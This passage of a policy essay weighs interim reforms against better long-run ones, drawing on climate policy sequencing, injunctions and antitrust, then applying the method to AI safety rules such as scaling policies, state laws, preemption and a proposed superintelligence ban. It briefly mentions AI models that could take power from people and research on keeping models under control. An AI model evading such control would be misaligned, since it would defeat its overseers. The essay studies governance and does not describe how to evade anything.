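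Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, tested whether countries follow this order. They studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and sorted climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon prices. For each pair of types, they checked which one countries usually adopted first. Carbon pricing came last or nearly last, on average 5 to 18 years after other policies.

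They also scored each country from 0 to 48 by how many types of policy it had in each of six sectors. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had higher scores than those that had not. Countries with higher scores also tended to set higher carbon prices, as one would expect if the earlier policies had removed obstacles.

But the policies would have appeared in the same order even if subsidies had delayed carbon pricing by 5 to 18 years. Voters who care about the climate could also explain both the larger number of policies and the carbon price. Linsenmeier and colleagues also note that governments already planning a carbon price may have adopted other policies to prepare for it. Such governments were following the method, but their success doesn't show how much the early steps improved the odds of adopting a carbon price. The study also left out Finland, Poland, Norway, Sweden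 and Denmark because their policy records were incomplete. All five had carbon taxes by the early 1990s, so they may have followed a different order.

The model of the US economy in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a country that starts with subsidies still needs later penalties about as large as those in a country that starts with penalties, if both are to achieve the same long-term emissions cuts. Driscoll argues in *Laying Green Groundwork* (2025), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, that subsidies should come first because they reduce the backlash against carbon taxes. Both can be right, since a subsidy might make a tax easier to pass without reducing how large the tax must be. But the case for starting with subsidies would then depend entirely on this political effect, which was too weak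 to save many of the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies.

A government that describes a measure as a first step should name the obstacle the measure is meant to remove and say how people can tell whether it is shrinking. For a clean steel subsidy, the test might be the price gap between clean and ordinary steel five years later.

### How courts preserve their options

Judges routinely rule on one kind of interim measure, the *preliminary injunction*, which is an order that a court makes before it has decided who is right. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) argues that its main function is to preserve options. If two people claim a house and one is about to demolish it, the house may be gone by the trial unless the judge forbids the demolition. An injunction can also show the parties how the judge is thinking, or speed up the result, but Bray thinks courts can do those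 things in other ways.

To decide whether to preserve an option, a judge first considers the risk of doing nothing. That risk depends on which remedy the court might lose, how much irreparable harm its loss would cause and how likely the court is to need it. The judge then considers the irreparable harm the order itself might cause. Harm that can be repaired later doesn't count on either side. A plaintiff who wins an injunction therefore usually has to post a *bond*, money that compensates the defendant if the order proves wrong. A defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by posting their own bond.

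The judge also considers what the court will learn. A judge can limit an injunction to a week or a year and change it as evidence comes in, and granting it doesn't commit the court to the same final decision. But an order can also prevent learning, because if a judge stops a new regulation before it takes effect, nobody finds out whether it would have been as costly as its critics predicted. Bray advises judges to design injunctions so that the court learns more, and not to try to prevent every harm in the meantime.

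Legislators can use the same approach. A ban on building in a forest while planners study a road preserves both the forest and the option of a road. The government could also require a gas company to post a bond that would pay for closing its plant early. But a lawsuit normally ends in a judgment or a settlement, and the parties have reasons to press for one, whereas nobody had to reach a final decision on the Barnett formula. A legislature that adopts an interim measure therefore also needs to set a deadline for the final decision.

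### The antitrust rule

Competition authorities face a similar choice when they investigate a company. The European Commission took six years to investigate Google's treatment of rival shopping sites, and critics said many of the rivals were too weak to compete by the end. An interim order could have protected them, but it would have harmed Google needlessly if its conduct had turned out to be legal.

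Caminade (2022), in *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations*, gives a rule for such cases. The authority should impose the order if

N × p > A × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the investigation will find the conduct illegal, N is the irreparable harm from wrongly doing nothing, and A is the irreparable harm from wrongly imposing the order.

Suppose N is $60 million, A is $20 million and p is 30 percent. The expected harm is $18 million from doing nothing and $14 million from acting, so the authority should act. It should do so whenever p is above A / (A + N), which is 25 percent here.

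| Circumstances | Expected harm from doing nothing | Expected harm from acting | Impose the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $18m | $14m | Yes |
| A longer investigation doubles both harms | $36m | $28m | Yes |
| The chance of illegality is 20 percent | $12m | $16m | No |
| Rivals can later recover $45m of their losses | $4.5m | $14m | No |
| A bond would repay the company $15m | $18m | $3.5m | Yes |
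| The authority fears $10m of damage to its reputation from a wrong order | $18m | $21m | No |

Doubling both harms doesn't change the decision, because only their relative size matters, but it raises the average cost of a wrong choice from $4 million to $8 million. The last row may help explain why authorities have used interim orders so rarely.

Under this rule, high stakes favor one side of a dispute over an interim policy only if they raise one harm more than the other, so the common argument that the stakes are too high for half-measures is not enough on its own. In the break-even examples, high stakes did favor one side, because a more valuable alternative increased the loss from blocking it but not the interim gain.

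Caminade explains that people can repair a harm only if they can measure it, one party can compensate the other, and the legal system can enforce payment. Political harms rarely meet these conditions. Nobody will compensate people for floods that an earlier climate law would have prevented, or pay campaigners for a strong law that a weak one blocked. Decisions about interim measures should therefore account for both harms.

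### Reforms that make later reforms easier

Barrett wants reformers to make institutions "better at getting better" instead of planning a route to an ideal society. Such institutions can try many promising solutions, keep what works, drop what doesn't and learn from both. Each reform is then a hypothesis to test. A reformer choosing between two interim measures of similar value should prefer the one that leaves society better able to improve further.

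A weak climate law might keep better options open by making companies report their emissions, letting states try different policies and requiring the government to publish the results. Any stricter law, whether a carbon tax or a tighter cap, could use that information. This is an advantage over policy sequencing, which requires people to know the later step in advance.

An interim reform can make a country better able to change in general while blocking one particular change, as Britain's Parliament Act of 1911 may have done. The Act replaced the House of Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them. Its preamble described a plan to replace the Lords with a chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis", which could not happen immediately and still hasn't happened. The Act made other reforms easier, because governments could now pass them without the Lords' consent.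 Parliament used it to shorten the delay in 1949 and to ban hunting with dogs in 2004. But the Act may also have made an elected chamber less urgent, since governments had less reason to replace a chamber that could no longer stop them.

Institutions that make good changes easier can also make bad ones easier. A government that can pass a strong climate law without the second chamber's consent can repeal it in the same way. Experiments also leave some people living under policies that fail, and legislators don't always learn when they have the chance. Bar-Siman-Tov found evidence from Israel that challenges the supposed link between temporary laws and policy experiments. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to learn, but somebody has to collect the evidence before that date.

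### When to refuse

Safeguards reduce the interim measure's value, so people have to repeat the break-even calculation after adding them. In the earlier case, the interim measure is worth 5 in the meantime and a further 20 if the alternative never comes. The alternative is worth 1,000 and has a 30 percent chance of coming without the measure, so refusing the measure is worth 300. If the measure cuts that chance to 26 percent, adopting it is worth about 280, and refusing is better.

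Suppose safeguards reduce the interim gain from 5 to 2 but keep the alternative's chance at 29 percent. Adopting the measure is then worth 306, which is better than refusing it. If the safeguards keep the chance only at 28 percent, adopting is worth 296, and refusing is still better. With stakes this high, a safeguard that reduces the interim gain by 3 points is worth adding if it preserves even a third of a percentage point of the alternative's chance, but refusing the measure may still be better.

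Reformers are most likely to be right to refuse an interim measure when it takes away something they can't easily get back, such as a regulator's powers, and its sponsors won't remove that part. If the measure would work without the clause and the sponsors would rather lose the whole bill than drop the clause, they may want to stop further reform. But they may instead have promised the clause to a legislator whose vote they need, in which case the choice is between the flawed measure and nothing.

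The better measure also needs a realistic chance of passing. A campaigner who refuses an interim measure should be able to name the people who would pass the better one and say roughly when. Refusing is easier to justify if that date is close, or if the interim measure would do little good before then or could still be accepted if the better one fails.

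## The method applied to weak and strong AI safety rules

People who want strict AI laws face much the same choice as campaigners did over the 2009 climate bill. AI companies have made voluntary safety promises, a few US states have passed light laws, and in September 2026 the White House signed a voluntary accord with six companies. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe see these measures as steps towards strong rules, while others expect them to make strong rules look unnecessary.

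They have at least two long-run alternatives in mind. The more ambitious is a binding international halt on *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until someone can show that it is safe. The other is a US law that makes companies test their models and lets a regulator keep a dangerous one off the market. A weak rule could easily help bring about the US law but not the international halt.

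### The 2023 debate over company policies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, but they didn't. That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *responsible scaling policy*. Under such a policy, a company says which AI capabilities its current safeguards can handle and promises to add safeguards, or pause, before going further. Anthropic listed test results that would require it to protect its models well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them.

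Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea, supported these policies partly because he thought they made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would otherwise have had significant reservations. He expected the policies to show regulators what companies could already do, and to give everyone practice with procedures that a law would need. He didn't think they could replace a law, because some companies would never adopt a policy and nobody would properly oversee those that did. But he thought there would probably be less action on safety without them.

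Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on its policy, described how companies' promises could become law. Companies would first promise to stop at certain capability levels. Governments would then impose the same conditions on everyone, which is easier when most companies have already agreed. Before a company could build a model capable of taking power from people, it would have to show that it understood how the model worked. Hubinger also argued that companies would accept strict conditions more readily if these applied only to future models. That is plausible, but delaying the conditions also gives companies a reason to drop them when those models get close.

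Holden Karnofsky, another supporter, said he would have the world pause if it were up to him. He saw the policies as a good compromise with people who worried less about AI than he did. Critics replied that this left out everyone who worried more. They feared that politicians would hear the word "responsible" and assume companies had the risks under control, and that governments would copy the companies' rules into law instead of writing stricter ones. They also asked for an example of an industry that had tightened weak voluntary standards within about five years. Aviation had done so, but over decades and after many crashes.

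Both sides wanted binding rules. They disagreed about whether voluntary ones would bring them closer, and later events provide some evidence.

### What happened to the company policies

Other companies did adopt policies. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, lists new or updated ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. He considers voluntary promises a normal stage on the way to regulation, in which companies find out what works before governments require it. Courts can also use common industry practice to judge whether a company was negligent, so a promise may have some legal force before any new law passes.

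Wildeford also warns that companies can withdraw their promises at any time, and that a company that keeps its promise may lose business to one that doesn't. Google had just dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave up its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

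California turned another part of these policies into law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of his reasons was a blocking argument, that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. In September 2025 he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers.

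SB 53 looks like the stepping-stone effect Christiano predicted, because legislators made compulsory something companies were already doing. But some companies may have written their policies because they expected a law. The effect was also limited, because each company still writes its own framework and can remove a promise to pause without breaking the law. The policies helped produce a transparency law, but there is little sign that they brought a halt closer. They also didn't stop California's legislators from passing the stronger bill in 2024, when several companies already had policies.

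### Taking a state law or waiting for a federal one

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. Several legal writers who took such disasters seriously opposed the bill or others like it. They thought the terms were vague, that states lacked the staff to enforce them, and that Congress should set one rule for the whole country.

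In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib answered critics of the RAISE Act by arguing that almost any law has the faults they identified. He said rejecting the act made sense only if they could describe a better law and give a reason to expect Congress to pass it. He saw no such reason, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules. If state laws later became a confusing patchwork, Congress could still override them.

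So far Salib has been right about Congress, which had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by early December 2026. He also predicted that states would copy one another's laws instead of writing incompatible ones. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after getting changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final version limited penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million to $30 million in the version Salib defended. Illinois lawmakers passed their own bill on the largest models in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

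New York may be a small case of blocking. California's SB 53 gave Governor Hochul and the AI companies a weaker standard to settle on, much as an existing law limits the next bargain in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model. But companies were already lobbying against New York's RAISE Act before SB 53 passed, and we don't know what Hochul would have done without California's example. She might have signed the stronger version, or she might have vetoed the whole bill, in which case SB 53 was a stepping stone that helped New York get a law.

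None of these laws would stop anyone from building superintelligence, but they could make a halt easier to achieve. Governments can't enforce a halt without knowing who is able to build such a system, and incident reports would help them find out. Reports and protected whistleblowers also make it more likely that the public hears about a frightening failure while there is still time to act. However, legislators may feel that they have already dealt with AI, and campaigners have limited time, though issuing a statement of support takes little of it. No stronger bill was competing with SB 53 in 2025, so supporting it didn't take votes from anything better.

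### Federal attempts to override state laws

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to attach a ban to the annual defense bill. Members of Congress opposed this ban in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), and the attempt failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

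The next proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, offered federal rules for the most advanced models in return for three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

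LawAI, a legal research group, also thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version called the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan published a summary of a further revision in November.

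Preemption is the clearest way for a weak AI law to block a stronger one. As with the Waxman-Markey bill, people can see in the text which powers would be lost. But Congress hasn't enacted preemption, so it hasn't blocked anything yet. The history suggests that refusing a draft can work. The 2025 proposal would have replaced state laws with almost nothing, while the 2026 bill included independent audits and compulsory safety frameworks. Critics of the June draft lost little by refusing it because its sponsors could still revise it, but defeating a finished bill is much riskier.

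Whether preemption is worth accepting depends on the long-run alternative. A parent who wants the state to regulate chatbots for children could lose that protection immediately. Someone who wants a halt on superintelligence has less to lose, because no state can stop development elsewhere. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal power to block models is closer to a halt than anything in SB 53. It might be worth accepting a few years of preemption to get that power, but it would not be worth accepting permanent preemption for a reporting requirement.

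State laws may also have helped create demand for a federal one. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said that federal standards must address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws." If so, the state laws acted as a stepping stone by creating supporters for the next reform, as with Germany's wind companies. But many of these supporters want a federal law because it would weaken the state laws.

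### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to these dates:

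| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

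The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a compulsory alternative by unanimous consent. His bill would have created a board to set enforceable standards and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill from passing that way. The order of events makes this look like blocking.

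However, the accord didn't cause the standstill in the Senate, which began before the accord existed. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported early that morning that talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Cruz's stated reasons were also unrelated to the accord. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted Congress to deal with state laws at the same time.

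The better evidence of blocking comes from the House. After the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson promised no legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles," with its internal controls and external review. We would expect this response if voluntary promises were replacing a law. But Johnson may have opposed a law anyway and found the accord a convenient reason. The evidence would be stronger if a legislator who had wanted compulsory rules gave them up and cited the accord.

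Other evidence suggests that the agreement is a stepping stone to binding rules. The signatories agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, spoke of starting a process that could lead to some form of certification. These are statements of intention, as was British ministers' statement in 1999 that a second stage of Lords reform would follow.

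The auditors could make more difference. One objection to the RAISE Act was that there might be too few independent auditors to check compliance. If six large companies hire auditors now, more people will learn how to do the work, and a law that requires audits, such as the FRONTIER Act, will be easier to carry out. Policy sequencing is meant to remove obstacles like this one. But the companies could also argue that they don't need a law because they already have auditors. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programs reduced demand for regulation most when every company in an industry had joined, so complacency should be a greater danger if Amazon and Microsoft, which are not among the six, sign too.

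Two months is too short a time to tell. So far the accord shows neither effect clearly.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and would pause advanced AI development. In November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

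The bill disproves only the strongest form of the blocking claim, that weak rules would keep strong ones off the agenda altogether. Its sponsors introduced it a year after SB 53 became law, when most large developers had safety policies. But its sponsors are among the most committed supporters of strict rules and would be the last to become complacent. Blocking depends on legislators who might have voted for a ban but now think audits are enough, and we can't tell how many of them there are from a bill that hasn't come close to passing. The bill also isn't evidence of a stepping-stone effect, since growing public fear of AI could have produced both the weak laws and the proposed ban.

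### How much blocking would be too much

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt is worth 100. In the first row of this table, a weak law is worth 1 before a halt could arrive and another 4 if a halt never comes. In the second row, the law does a tenth as much good. The break-even rule gives the largest drop in the chance of a halt that would be worth accepting to get the law.

| Value of the weak law | If a halt has a 5% chance without it | If a halt has a 20% chance without it |
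|---|---|---|
| 1 in the meantime, 4 more if no halt comes | 5 points (any fall) | 4.4 points |
| 0.1 in the meantime, 0.4 more if no halt comes | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

Two people who both expect the weak law to lower the chance of a halt by one percentage point should therefore disagree about the law if one thinks it does ten times as much good as the other does. Much of the dispute over blocking may be about whether safety plans and audits prevent catastrophes. Someone who thinks these measures barely help should worry about even slight blocking, but should also value a slight stepping-stone effect. In the second row, raising the chance of a halt by half a percentage point would roughly double the law's value.

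The chance of a halt in the next two years is probably low with or without weak rules. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono uses the threat of a veto to argue for a light law (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Supporters of strong rules can accept his forecast without preferring a light law. A serious AI disaster could change these odds quickly.

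In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, reformers should accept the best deal available when they expect the next proposer and the next veto player to want opposite things. That condition fits the next two years. If reformers expect to control both Congress and the presidency from 2029, they have more reason to worry that a weak law will become the starting point for that later bargain. An expiry date would reduce that risk. If Congress passed a three-year preemption in 2027, it would end in 2030, about a year into the next president's term.

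All this assumes that 2029 is not too late. If someone builds a dangerous superintelligence before then, a delay has the same effect as a permanent block. A weak arrangement could also become permanent if AI systems enforced it. Salib and Wildeford both worry that AI is moving faster than legislators. Salib concludes that people should accept the law that is available, while Wildeford thinks governments may have to impose strong rules sooner than they normally would, before companies have had time to test them voluntarily. People can do both unless passing the first law makes the second harder to pass. On the present evidence, a state law that requires reports and leaves stricter rules possible is worth supporting, even for someone who wants a halt. A federal law that prevents stricter rules and gives no one the power to stop a dangerous model is a much worse choice.

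### A similar dispute in technical research

Some AI safety researchers and writers argue that interim work in their own field blocks better long-run solutions. Much current research tries to make today's models reliable and keep them under control. They expect this research to succeed, but expect most of its solutions to fail on systems far more capable than people. Researchers who make steady, visible progress attract the attention and funding, so fewer people look for methods that would work on those systems. Companies may then trust the methods they have. As with cheap gas and clean energy, the interim work redirects research. The danger is that researchers, like the walker in the fog, get stuck on the nearest hill.

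Defenders reply that near-term work teaches researchers what they need to know, because they can test ideas on real models instead of guessing about future ones. It may also delay a disaster, giving other researchers more time. If methods developed on weaker models keep working on stronger ones with small changes, near-term work contributes to the long-run solution. The critics have a better case if the old methods fail on each new generation of models, although researchers would have learned that from the near-term work too. Even then, showing that near-term work blocks other approaches would require evidence that it takes people and money from them. It could instead help those approaches by bringing new researchers into the field, if some of them later move to the harder problem.

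### Observations that would settle the dispute

Most of the evidence so far is about what people said in the weeks around a vote or signing. The next two years should provide better evidence.

| What to watch | Evidence of blocking | Evidence of a stepping-stone effect |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators who wanted compulsory rules before the accord | They drop their bills and cite the accord | They use its commitments as the text of a bill |
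| Lobbying by the six companies | They cite their auditors as a reason to reject a law on audits | They support a law that would bind their competitors too |
| A company that misses a deadline | Nobody acts because the accord is still in place | Congress or a state makes the commitment compulsory |
| A federal AI law | It prevents states from passing stricter rules | It sets a minimum and gives a regulator the power to stop a model |
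| A serious AI incident | Officials say existing rules are enough | Reports required by state laws help legislators write stricter ones |
| Groups campaigning for a halt | They lose members and donors soon after weak laws pass | Their new supporters come from the campaigns for those laws |

Public fear of AI could drive several of these changes at once. Researchers could separate its effect from the accord's with a survey experiment that randomly divides voters into three groups. They would tell the first group about the accord, tell the second about the accord and also that it is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits, and tell the third nothing. They would then ask everyone about compulsory testing and about a halt. If support fell only in the first group, explaining the accord's limits would be enough to prevent complacency. Researchers should repeat the survey with congressional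 staff, whose bosses will vote on any law. They should also ask about the two policies separately, because the accord could increase support for compulsory testing while reducing support for a halt.
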